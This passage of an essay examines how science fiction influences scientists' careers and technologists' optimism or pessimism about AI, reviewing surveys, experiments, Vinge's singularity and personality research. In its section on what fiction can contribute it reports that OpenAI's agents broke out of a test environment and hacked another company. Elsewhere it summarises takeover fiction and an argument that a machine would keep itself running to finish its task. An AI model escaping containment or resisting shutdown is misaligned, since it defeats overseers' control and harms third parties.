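Several of these works are not science fiction. None of the six roles is to make somebody hopeful or fearful about AI, although the last two could do either. Banks's Culture, for example, is a civilisation of plenty in which benevolent machines run most things. A researcher who pictures the future that way has a reason to want it soon.

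Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call their study a pilot. Interviews like these can reveal kinds of influence that nobody had thought to ask about, but a list of six roles doesn't show how many of the twenty interviewees felt each influence, or how many felt none. Even exact counts would be weak evidence about the whole profession. If ten of twenty randomly chosen researchers credited Asimov, the true share could plausibly lie between 27 and 73 per cent. And if a tenth of all researchers had shared some experience, about one such sample in eight would include none of them. Dillon wants larger studies to test the categories.

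### Drawing people into science

The best numbers come from astronomy. In *Evidencing the Interaction between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, Stanway (2022) describes a poster at the UK's National Astronomy Meeting that July, where people could place a sticker to show whether they loved or loathed science fiction and whether it had influenced their career or life choices. By the end of the week, the poster had 239 stickers. In *On the links between Astronomy, Astronomers, and Science Fiction*, Boissier (2024) put similar questions to French astronomers through an online form and got 110 replies.

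| Answer | British astronomers (Stanway) | French astronomers (Boissier) |
|---|---|---|
| Like science fiction, influenced by it | 157 (66%) | 51 (46%) |
| Like it, not influenced | 66 (28%) | 46 (42%) |
| Dislike it, not influenced | 9 (4%) | 13 (12%) |
| Dislike it, influenced | 7 (3%) | 0 |

Stanway's poster was about science fiction, so fans had more reason to stop at it. She thinks most of the people who left no sticker never noticed it among some 180 posters in a crowded hall. Even if all of them were indifferent to the genre, 35 per cent of the 643 people who attended in person liked science fiction and 26 per cent thought it had influenced them, which are still large shares.

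French respondents were almost as likely as British ones to like science fiction (88 per cent against 93), but much less likely to say it had influenced them (46 per cent against 69). Boissier guesses that the French do not regard science fiction as serious literature, so French astronomers are less ready to acknowledge its influence. If so, the answers partly reflect how respectable the genre is. Science fiction may also have influenced fewer French careers, or the different survey methods may have produced the gap. The replies cannot show which explanation is right, because they record only what people believe about their own past.

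Even people who accurately remember what they read at the age of twelve can't tell from memory what they would have done without it. Fleischmann and Templeton (2009), in *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, interviewed 14 people at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center about how they had chosen their careers. The interviewees mentioned ten kinds of influence, including science fiction, the space programme, school, family, luck, the job market and a fascination with the night sky. Fleischmann and Templeton warn that inquiries into childhood influences are highly speculative, because the influences are often impossible to separate. An engineer who watched the Moon landing, had a physicist for an aunt and read Arthur C. Clarke may credit Clarke only because that is the best story to tell.

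Surveys of scientists also leave out everybody who read the same books and became something else. If 80 per cent of the children in a town read science fiction, and 5 per cent of both readers and non-readers become scientists, then 80 per cent of the town's scientists will be former readers. Many of them may sincerely credit the books with their choice of career, even though readers were no more likely than other children to become scientists.

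Orthia (2019), as summarised by Stanway, surveyed 575 people who were interested in both science and the television series *Doctor Who*. Most thought the programme had influenced their view of the world and of science, but at least three quarters said it had not affected their choice of education or career. A single programme ought to have less effect than a whole genre. When the scientific society Sigma Xi asked its members *Did Science Fiction Influence You?*, the "overwhelming" answer was yes, but members who felt no influence had little reason to reply.

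### Do readers come to trust science, or the reverse?

A child who already loves science may pick up science fiction because it is about planets and robots. In that case, science fiction would be popular among scientists without having led any of them into science. Stanway found some support for this in an earlier survey of 36 members of her research group at the University of Warwick. Several said that their interest in science had come first. One said that science fiction plays up to the sense of wonder they had felt at age five, reading books about the planets. Others had been inspired more by real events and factual programmes, such as the Moon landings and Carl Sagan's documentary series *Cosmos*, than by fiction.

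Readers of science fiction tend to credit it with increasing their trust in science. Between November 2015 and November 2016, 909 people answered an online survey for readers of science fiction and fantasy. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 62 per cent said that reading the genre made them more likely to believe in real science, and 53 per cent thought it would make doubters more open to science. But many respondents found the survey through online groups for fans and professional writers, who naturally think well of the genre. Four fifths had been to university, which could explain their trust in science equally well, and the survey had no comparison group of people who avoid the genre. Although 87 per cent had started reading science fiction before they were 15, children can become fascinated by dinosaurs or rockets long before that age.

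An older survey casts doubt on the idea that science fiction fans are especially scientific in outlook. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge gave a questionnaire to 379 people at the 1978 World Science Fiction Convention in Phoenix, Arizona. *In Search of Delusion* (Bainbridge, 1979) reports that 39 per cent of those who answered were sure that extrasensory perception (ESP) exists and another 28 per cent thought it probably does. Only 3 per cent ruled it out. The more firmly people believed in ESP, the more they liked occult literature and television programmes about ancient mysteries and flying saucers.

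Bainbridge suspected that fiction encourages such beliefs, for instance when Mr Spock reads minds in *Star Trek*. His figures on the 1978 fans can't show this, since people who already believe in ESP may enjoy stories about it, and he did not compare the fans with the general public. The figures do show that a person can love science fiction without sharing the scientific consensus.

Science fiction and interest in science probably influence each other. One person at NASA told Fleischmann and Templeton that science fiction "kept me interested in science and astronomy", which describes an interest that already existed and might otherwise have faded. To measure the genre's effect, researchers would have to follow children from before they started reading it, or randomly assign stories to readers.

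### Suggesting what to build

Dillon points out that Clarke proposed the communications satellite, the usual example of an invention credited to fiction, in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World* rather than in a story. One of his works of fiction did lead Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trying and failing to design a pulley that would haul things into space. Dillon concludes that claims of direct influence are very rare and often turn out to be untrue or less clear than they seem.

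Spaceflight is a better case. Jules Verne's novels reached Russian readers in the 1860s and 1870s. According to *Making Spaceflight Modern* (Siddiqi, 2007), such fiction partly inspired Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a self-educated village schoolteacher. He had to work out the mathematics of spaceflight himself, and published his first work on it in 1903. In 1933 Philip Cleator, a keen science fiction reader from Cheshire, founded the British Interplanetary Society. Many of its early members were science fiction writers or fans, according to *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986), and Clarke joined at 19. Michaud quotes Bainbridge's view that spaceflight may be the best example of an idea that science fiction kept alive until the rest of society was ready to accept it.

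Science fiction rarely appears in ordinary research papers. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018) searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, for six science fiction terms and examined 175 references in 83 papers, or about one paper in 70. These papers dealt with new ways of controlling computers, changes to the human body, robots and AI, design theory, and visions of future computing. The count is a poor measure of influence, because engineers can take an idea from a film without mentioning it, and some may mention a film only to make their first paragraph livelier.

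Company founders sometimes acknowledge the influence of science fiction more openly. The science magazine Nautilus reports that Elon Musk has called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and the website Big Think adds that he named three of SpaceX's landing drones after starships in Banks's books. The names obviously come from Banks, but it is harder to tell where the ambitions come from. Nautilus notes that Banks's utopia banishes billionaires to the most backward corners of the galaxy. Musk evidently took what appealed to him from the novels and left the rest, so his earlier tastes must have shaped his reading of them. A founder also has a commercial reason to tell customers and recruits that the company grew out of a childhood dream.

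### From Vinge's fiction to a forecast

Yann LeCun calls an AI takeover science fiction, and machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan says the same of the word "superintelligence". These ideas did come partly from science fiction. Vernor Vinge, who did most to popularise the term "singularity" for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, was both a novelist and a computer scientist at San Diego State University.

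Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* retells the plot of Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981). A group of hackers fights an opponent called the Mailman, which at first poses as one of them. In the last scene they learn that the Mailman is a program. The US National Security Agency had designed it to sit in a computer network and slowly gather data and awareness, but cancelled the project and accidentally left some of the code behind. It grew with the networks until it could take over computers all over the world.

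In January 1983 Vinge wrote an opinion piece for *Omni* magazine, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" (*Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*). Ten years later he presented the idea at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He reasoned that intelligent machines would produce still more intelligent ones, so progress would keep speeding up. He compared the change to "the rise of human life on Earth" and thought that it might take years or only hours, and that nobody could foresee what lay beyond it.

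The central argument did not originate in fiction. Vinge credited the mathematician John von Neumann, and *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces the idea of runaway AI through von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s, to Jack Good. Good had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, and two decades later he described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine repeatedly improves itself.

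Vinge used fiction to picture how this might happen. He cited a short story by Greg Bear as an example of a transformation that takes only hours, and one by Larry Niven when discussing the psychological problems of living forever as a digital mind. He also raised the possibility that the internet might suddenly wake up, which is similar to what happens in *True Names*.

Technologists then took up the idea and drew different lessons from it. In September 1998, members of the Extropians email list, who had high hopes for technology, debated it with Vinge. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes two messages from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Ray Kurzweil welcomed the singularity and brought it to a wide readership with a book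 in the following decade. Bill Joy took Kurzweil's forecasts of machine intelligence just as seriously but wanted to give up some of the research.

Vinge's scenario concerns how powerful the technology will be and how soon it will arrive. Vinge left open whether to look forward to it, listing both human extinction and rule by "benevolent gods" as possibilities. So the scenario may help explain why Kurzweil, Joy and Yudkowsky all expected so much of AI, but it can't explain why they felt so differently about it.

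People who know the fiction well do not always believe in the singularity either. Ramez Naam has written novels about networking and uploading human minds, and he lectured at the Singularity University. Yet he was one of the idea's most vocal critics, and told Popular Science that engineers were only building better specialised systems. That observation is now out of date, because engineers have since built general-purpose AI models. Appearing in a novel does not weaken an argument that machines will improve themselves, although Popular Science treated the singularity's roots in science fiction as a reason to doubt it.

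### Shared references and different tastes

Astronomers have named a program for modelling supernovae TARDIS, after the time machine in *Doctor Who*, and a survey of early galaxies BoRG, after the aliens in *Star Trek*. Stanway lists many more of these jokes, which help insiders feel that they belong, but she estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of astronomers may dislike them or find them off-putting. Dillon has a similar worry about AI, because her interviews suggest that white men from Britain and America wrote most of the stories its researchers share. People who don't know or don't like those stories may conclude that the field is not for them.

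Science fiction fans are also common in circles that discuss the future of technology. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) polled its online audience, and *IEET Audience Passionate Science Fiction Fans* (IEET, 2013) reports that 54 per cent of the 400 respondents claimed to know the genre from H. G. Wells to the present. About a quarter liked it either on the page or on the screen, and only a fifth were indifferent. Fans were probably more likely to respond, but if the true figures are anywhere near these, simply liking science fiction can explain little of the disagreement within such a group.

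Science fiction fans differ in the kinds they like. For *The Shape of Science Fiction as Perceived by the Fans*, Bainbridge and Dalziel (1978) asked 130 editors of American fan magazines and their associates to rate 27 authors and 17 types of literature. Two of the main groups that emerged from the ratings were "hard science" and "New Wave". Hard-science stories, by writers such as Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, build on facts or speculations from the exact sciences and are usually optimistic about progress. Fans of the New Wave, whose leading author was Harlan Ellison, tended to like experimental styles, stories that probe personal feelings, and fiction about the harmful effects of scientific progress. Fans who liked one type tended to like the other less.

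These tastes went together with other attitudes. Bainbridge and Dalziel measured the links with gamma, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1. Among all pairs of fans who differ on both questions, it is the share that fit the pattern minus the share that go against it. Gamma was 0.51 between liking the New Wave and left-wing politics, so when two fans differed on both, the one further to the left was keener on the New Wave about 75 per cent of the time. The link between liking hard science and right-wing politics was weaker, at 0.26, or 63 per cent of pairs. Fans who liked hard science also tended to enjoy factual reports about spaceflight (0.36, or 68 per cent).

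Two engineers who grew up reading science fiction may therefore have taken from it quite different ideas about what technology does to people. However, Bainbridge and Dalziel asked fans what they liked but not when they began to like it, so a fan who already admired the space programme may have chosen novels that portrayed it favourably.

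## Whether science fiction makes people hopeful or fearful

Enthusiasts and pessimists about technology have often read the same books. Kurzweil, Joy and Yudkowsky all took the singularity seriously but came to want very different things. If science fiction explains any of the disagreement between such people, it must have affected them differently.

Technologists may have read different kinds of science fiction, since some fans preferred hard science fiction and others the New Wave. They may also have read it at different ages or in different decades. Someone who was 14 in 1955 would have found magazines full of rockets, while someone who was 14 in 1990 might have started with cyberpunk, whose hackers live in squalid cities controlled by corporations. The same work may also affect people differently. After watching *The Terminator*, one viewer might fear military computers and another might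 want to build a robot.

Claims about age and period remain mostly guesswork because researchers can't run experiments that randomly assign people's childhoods, as they can with the stories people read.

### Experiments with films, stories and robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the common suspicion that films have made the public afraid of autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. They describe their 2018 experiment in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, including several that featured killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons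 "killer robots" affected people's opinions.

Neither the reminder nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But with about 500 people in each half, the experiment would more likely than not have missed a shift of less than six percentage points.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to armed robots, and being asked about films first strengthened their opposition. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, but their article gives no figure for it. Only the order of the questions was random, so heavy viewers may differ from other people in many ways besides their viewing. The reminder of films apparently did change their answers, at least for the length of the questionnaire. This matters for technologists because many of them are fans, but a roboticist can oppose armed robots and still want household ones as soon as possible.

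Studies of unarmed robots have found the opposite tendency. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Mara and Appel (2015) had 75 people interact with a humanlike robot called Telenoid. Some first read a short story, some read a leaflet that told no story, and the rest read nothing. The leaflet helped to separate the effect of a story from the effect of information. The story made the robot less eerie, which Mara and Appel explain by saying that stories give meaning to a strange object. If the groups were equal, each had 25 people. With so few, a difference has to reach roughly half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread, before researchers can tell it from chance, so small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

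Appel and other colleagues found that viewers of a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer understanding of such robots than viewers of a different film. Viewers with a clearer understanding felt a closer link between the robots and themselves, which predicted greater acceptance. Viewers were randomly assigned to the films, which supports the conclusion that the robot film caused the clearer understanding, but the later links are only correlations between viewers' answers.

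Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, surveyed 379 Americans aged 60 to 86. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, they asked people to list up to three films featuring a robot. People who remembered more films were less anxious about robots, even when the robots they remembered were threatening. But all 379 named at least one film (160 named one, 129 named two and 90 named three), so the survey had no comparison group that remembered none. Because it was not an experiment, the cause may also run the other way, with people who are comfortable with robots watching more films about them and remembering them better. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a preliminary study from 2011, found a similar correlation and has the same weakness.

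Feeling at ease with a robot is different from wanting AGI soon. The best figures on attitudes to AI come from Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, funding and banning it. They adjusted for politics, religion, education, news habits and several other factors.

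People who watched science fiction nearly every day scored about 0.12 points higher in March than people who rarely or never watched it. Their support also rose about 0.06 points more over the following months. Neither difference was statistically significant. For comparison, women scored 0.21 points lower than men.

People seem to react differently to science fiction depending on what else they hear about technology, so the average may hide opposite reactions. Watching it was associated with rising support among people who also followed technology news, but with falling support among those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues. These two patterns, plus a third involving news and conversation, explained only an extra 0.8 per cent of the variation in people's later opinions.

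Brewer and colleagues also asked what first came to mind when people thought about AI. About one in ten mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*, and these people were no less supportive of AI than others with similar backgrounds. Written arguments seem to matter more than images. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil, 2021) reports an experiment in which people who read that AI would bring social progress supported it more than people who read that it would open a Pandora's box. Images of menacing film AIs made no difference on average, although support was lowest when they accompanied the Pandora's box text.

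*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025), a later survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators, linked science fiction to both hope and worry. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art and also more likely to believe that the generators would take jobs. Perhaps science fiction makes people expect more from AI, both good and bad, but people who already expect a lot from AI may also enjoy science fiction more.

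Recent experiments have used stories about the participant's own future instead of films. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two randomised experiments in which people worked with an AI to write stories about their own lives under different policies on science funding or satellite cybersecurity. The stories made the consequences feel closer. Policy opinions changed substantially on satellites but only weakly on science funding, and they changed more among people who knew less about the issue. If the same is true of AI, stories should affect longtime AI researchers less than newcomers.

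*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical and especially violent political action. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the stories did not reduce people's trust in politics.

Almost none of the people in these studies were scientists. The studies measured reactions to one story or film, or compared adults with different viewing habits, and none followed young readers into a career. The results make it unlikely that science fiction has a large, uniform effect on public opinion, but they don't rule out that reading many science fiction novels at 13 has a lasting effect on a few future engineers.

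### Generalising from fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks fiction misleads people who know perfectly well that it is fiction. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, the first response is a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He describes an error with several steps:

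1. A writer chooses events because they make a good story. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. This may be much likelier than a war that human heroes win, but it would be dull to watch.
2. The writer has to commit to one course of events. A forecaster can give a weapon a 30 per cent chance of being a sword and a 20 per cent chance of being a crowbar, but a novelist has to put one of them in the hero's hand.
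3. The audience remembers all these details as a package with a short name, such as "the Matrix".
4. When somebody asks what AI will do, the package comes to mind at once, and people treat it like a historical precedent. They don't believe the film. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But they ask whether AI "led to" nuclear war there, as they might ask about a war in fourteenth-century Italy.
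5. They then argue about whether that particular future will happen, and neglect all the others.

A detailed story can be improbable even when each part of it is plausible. If a plot depends on ten independent details, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent. A reader who finds every page believable can easily overlook this.

Yudkowsky thinks much of the harm comes from the fifth step. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. A future as specific as *The Matrix* might need 100 bits before anyone should think it as likely as not, and 98 of those just to deserve attention among all the alternatives. Someone who starts by asking "Will AI put us in capsules?" is giving that future attention without the 98 bits of evidence.

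Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vinge novel who has advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that Blumenthal had never existed.

The same reasoning applies to hopeful fiction. Someone who has read many of Banks's Culture novels can easily picture kind machines, abundant goods and contented citizens, and may forget that each is a separate assumption. Treder (2010), in *Life is Not a Science Fiction Story*, complained about people who expect "radical, wondrous changes" around every corner because they have read about them. Grba warns that the appeal of science fiction can "sweeten" a concept for engineers whether or not it is sound.

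Most of the 60 students in Budapest whom Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed for *Envisioning AI futures* did not expect the worst. If the error were common and strong, most should have, because films show more bad futures than good ones. Vicsek and Pinter asked the students, none of whom was studying science or technology, to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what they thought would happen. More than half found the bad future easier to describe. They readily thought of robot uprisings and machine dictatorships, whereas their good futures tended to feature smart homes and robots that wash the dishes.

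The students generally thought such nightmares unlikely and put them 100 to 200 years away, but they considered the modest improvements achievable. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative. Vicsek and Pinter's interviews support Yudkowsky's claim that films fill people's imaginations, but they are evidence against the idea that whatever is easy to imagine automatically seems probable.

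The films had some influence on what the students expected. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic; most often, students said it exaggerates a real problem. Eight said it had not influenced them at all, but seven of them had brought it up unprompted during the interview.

Even if the error is common among technologists, it explains their disagreement only if they draw on different stories or if some of them resist the error better than others. Nobody has measured either. Yudkowsky, who named the error, became a leading pessimist about AI, so being wary of drawing conclusions from films evidently doesn't necessarily make a person hopeful.

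### Stories as plans

The novelist Charles Stross accuses some of the richest enthusiasts of treating science fiction stories as plans. In Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction...*, he cites Elon Musk's hope of colonising Mars, Jeff Bezos's preference for giant orbital habitats and Peter Thiel's funding of research on AI and life extension. He also cites the $10 billion Mark Zuckerberg spent on the Metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.

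Stross suggests first that the billionaires absorbed the politics of the books. He traces American science fiction to Hugo Gernsback, who founded the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926 and favoured stories that combined business success, frontier colonialism and an uncritical faith in technology. His second explanation is that the billionaires missed the point of the books, which he illustrates with a joke by the game designer Alex Blechman about a company that proudly announces it has built the Torment Nexus from the novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

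These explanations differ on whether the billionaires understood the books. They did if the books preached faith in technology, but if the books were warnings, the enthusiasm must have come from somewhere else. Boucher and McAvan (2026) describe misreading as the generally accepted explanation, but the critics they quote disagree about what the billionaires read. Stross blames the classics available in the 1970s, while Sam Freedman blames the cyberpunk of the 1980s and 1990s. Freedman thinks today's technology leaders see cyberpunk's dystopias as prophecies of a world they must escape, which would mean a frightening book could make its reader more eager to build rockets.

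Both critics rely on the resemblance between famous technology projects and famous science fiction plots. The resemblance is decent evidence of where some of the ideas came from, and the word "Metaverse" itself comes from a novel. But it does little to show that the books made anybody enthusiastic, because millions of people read them without wanting to live on Mars. Stross, who must know the genre at least as well as Musk does, finds these plans alarming.

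Stross argues more convincingly that novelists are entertainers who recycle one another's material, and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental". If so, a novel about a Martian city is no evidence of whether people could build one or would enjoy living there. To argue against the city, Stross would need separate arguments about cost, safety and politics. The Adam Smith Institute's *Well, yes, those Sci-Fi dystopias* replies that much science fiction explores the political results of a particular technology, and that many of these results are grim partly because a happy society makes a poor plot.

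### A common ancestry

*AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a post on the statistics blog West Coast Stat Views, traces the pessimists to the same books. It argues that "techno-optimists" expect technological change to be big and fast, but don't necessarily expect people to like it. Those who expect a golden age and those who expect extermination are therefore two sects of one movement. The movement's ideas come mainly from postwar science fiction, which most members encountered through films, television and comics.

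The post's main example is Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", which appeared in *Playboy* in January 1965. It is an early version of a now familiar plot in which a sufficiently complex system spontaneously becomes superintelligent and develops a will to survive and dominate.

The post rightly separates the size of the change from its desirability. But the shared books can explain only why both sects believe AI will soon be enormously powerful, not why they split. The post also has no data on what either group read or watched, and its history leaves out Jack Good, who reached the idea of an intelligence explosion by argument.

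Clarke's plot is also a poor summary of what the pessimists now argue. Hinton thinks a machine would try to stay running in order to finish its task, not that a survival instinct would simply appear once the machine was large enough. He may be wrong, but pointing to a story from 1965 doesn't identify a mistake in his reasoning.

### What fiction can contribute

Stories can help with forecasting by raising possibilities that nobody had considered. In Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names*, a program that its makers left behind on a network spreads to computers around the world. Forty-five years later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. An early reader of the novella could usefully have asked what would stop a program from getting out. But the novella was not evidence of when this would happen, and the break-in doesn't make the rest of its plot any more likely.

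*Weaponized AI Narratives* (2026) treats science fiction as "speculative modelling" and compares the risks in stories about armed AI with the features of real weapons. This is a sensible use of fiction because the evidence comes from the weapons themselves.

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) want scientists to simulate future technologies, randomly assign people to different versions and measure how they behave. They admit there are serious doubts about the validity of such experiments, since people may not behave in a simulation as they would in the real future, and they suggest limiting which technologies to study. At best, these experiments can show how people would react to a technology, but not whether engineers will be able to build it.

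### "That is science fiction"

LeCun and Michael I. Jordan both use the phrase to dismiss forecasts about AI. As an argument, it could mean at least three things.

Dismissing a forecast as science fiction could mean claiming that an event won't happen because it happens in stories. This is invalid, since Jules Verne wrote about people travelling to the Moon a century before NASA sent them there. If 5 per cent of the developments people seriously discuss will happen, and novelists choose among them purely for drama, then about 5 per cent of the developments in novels will happen too. Learning that one of them appears in a novel shouldn't change anyone's estimate of its likelihood. Appearing in a novel would count against a forecast only if novelists tended to avoid futures that come true. A complete plot is still less likely to come true than its central idea, because all the details have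 to be right as well.

Alternatively, the speaker may mean that nobody knows how to build the technology. That is a real argument, whether or not novelists have written about the subject, but it needs regular checking. In 2010 Treder listed things that would be true "if life was a science fiction story", including serious plans to remake Mars and AI equal to humans. In real life, he wrote, supercomputers were grinding away mindlessly at various projects. Mars is still a desert, but more than a fifth of the AI researchers whom Cybernews surveyed in 2026 thought AGI already existed. Treder had put forecasts with very different prospects under one label. His best argument was that people had spent the past fifty years predicting human-level AI within ten years, and it had nothing to do with fiction.

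Finally, it could mean that the other person got the idea from a film. This claim about the cause of a belief may be false. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have often said that the public's fears come from films, but when Young and Carpenter let people explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections. Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) adds that film and television are also full of armed robots that audiences are meant to like, such as Lieutenant Commander Data in *Star Trek*, so it isn't obvious why viewers would learn only fear from what they watch.

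Vicsek and Pinter warn that the phrase may lead people to dismiss a real problem because it resembles a science fiction plot. If people did this consistently, a film about any risk would make it seem less serious. LeCun doesn't need the phrase, because people can check his forecast of gradual progress against what AI systems do.

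## Temperament: personality, anxiety and optimism

The same novels and films leave some technologists eager and others afraid, so the difference may lie in their temperament, meaning their stable tendencies of feeling and reaction, such as anxiety or optimism. Some people expect things to turn out well whatever the subject, while others expect trouble, and they tend to stay that way for years.

If temperament affects enthusiasm directly, then when two people have the same beliefs about AI, the more anxious one will tend to be less enthusiastic. That might be why Tom wants AGI postponed and Ana wants it soon, even though the two engineers agree about the danger. But temperament might also affect beliefs, so if Tom were more nervous, he might think catastrophe more likely.

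Comparing everybody would mix personality's direct effect on enthusiasm with its indirect effect through beliefs, while comparing only people with the same beliefs would show just the direct effect. To separate the two, researchers need to measure personality, beliefs about the technology and enthusiasm in the same people, but most studies measure only personality and a general attitude to AI.

### Questionnaires

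The standard measure of personality, the Big Five, scores each person on openness (curiosity and a taste for novelty), conscientiousness (self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth towards others) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and other unpleasant feelings). Psychologists identified these traits by asking people to rate themselves on thousands of descriptions and working out which ratings tend to go together.

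Sleegers and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey personality traits in the EA community*, used a very short version with ten items, two for each trait. For each item, people rated from 1 to 7 how well a pair of adjectives described them. The two pairs for neuroticism were "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable". Researchers reverse the rating for the calm pair and then average the two, so someone who answers 5 for the anxious pair and 2 for the calm pair (reversed to 6) scores 5.5.

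Dispositional optimism is a general expectation that things will go well. Psychologists usually measure it with the Life Orientation Test, in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best." They often measure trait anxiety with a questionnaire about how people generally feel, rather than how they feel at the moment. Trait anxiety overlaps heavily with neuroticism.

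None of these questionnaires mentions technology, so they can measure temperament separately from the attitudes it is meant to explain. *Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people who felt anxious about learning to use AI had less positive attitudes towards it. That finding is nearly circular, because feeling anxious about learning to use AI is close to being a negative attitude towards it.

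### Personality and attitudes to AI

The figures below come from two studies that measured positive and negative attitudes to AI separately. *GAAIS-J* tested a Japanese version of a common questionnaire on a sample that, judging by the significance levels, must have contained several thousand people. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* covers 253 medical students in China. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in perfect step, −1 means that one falls in perfect step as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

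| Trait | Positive attitudes, Japan | Negative attitudes, Japan | Positive attitudes, China | Negative attitudes, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.30 | −0.19 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 | −0.23 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | −0.22 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.04 | −0.26 |

More open people had more positive attitudes toward AI in both the Japanese and Chinese samples, and extraversion hardly mattered in either. Conscientious people liked AI more in Japan and less in China, and the difference is too large to be chance. In Japan, more neurotic people had slightly weaker positive attitudes and slightly stronger negative ones. In China, neuroticism had almost no connection with positive attitudes, and more neurotic students had weaker negative ones.

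It would be strange if anxious students had fewer complaints about AI than calm ones. Researchers sometimes reverse the scores for negative items, so that a high score means few complaints. If the Chinese team did this, its results for neuroticism, agreeableness and openness are in the same direction as the Japanese results. If it did not, students high in openness had both more positive and more negative attitudes toward AI, like the AI scientists who expected high risks and high benefits.

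In most other studies, too, anxious people are warier of AI. PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* reports that worriers saw AI more negatively in both an Arab and a British sample. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* found that, among medical students in China, those who were more neurotic were more concerned about data privacy and security. Such concerns are very different from a fear of extinction, and an anxious person might well have similar ones about online banking.

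Results for other traits vary from study to study. In the research PsyPost describes, extraversion and conscientiousness were associated with positive views among Arab participants, and agreeableness was among British participants. *Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI* cites one study in which agreeable students found AI less useful and another in which they viewed it more favourably. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (2025), which also compared Arab and British samples, concluded that personality mattered less than expected. People who enjoyed hard thinking or felt in control of their lives were more accepting of AI.

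Part of the confusion may come from treating "AI" as a single thing. *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that agreeable people seem more receptive to AI tools when they use them directly, but more cautious about their broader use. A programmer can be delighted with an assistant that fixes her code and still hope that AGI is fifty years away, but most personality studies would record only her delight.

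### From a correlation to variance explained

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained. In Japan, neuroticism had a correlation of −0.172 with positive attitudes, so it accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance in those attitudes. Openness, with a correlation of 0.302, accounts for about 9 per cent.

These figures mean that if two Japanese respondents were picked at random, the more neurotic one would have the less positive attitude to AI about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The more open one would have the more positive attitude about 60 per cent of the time.

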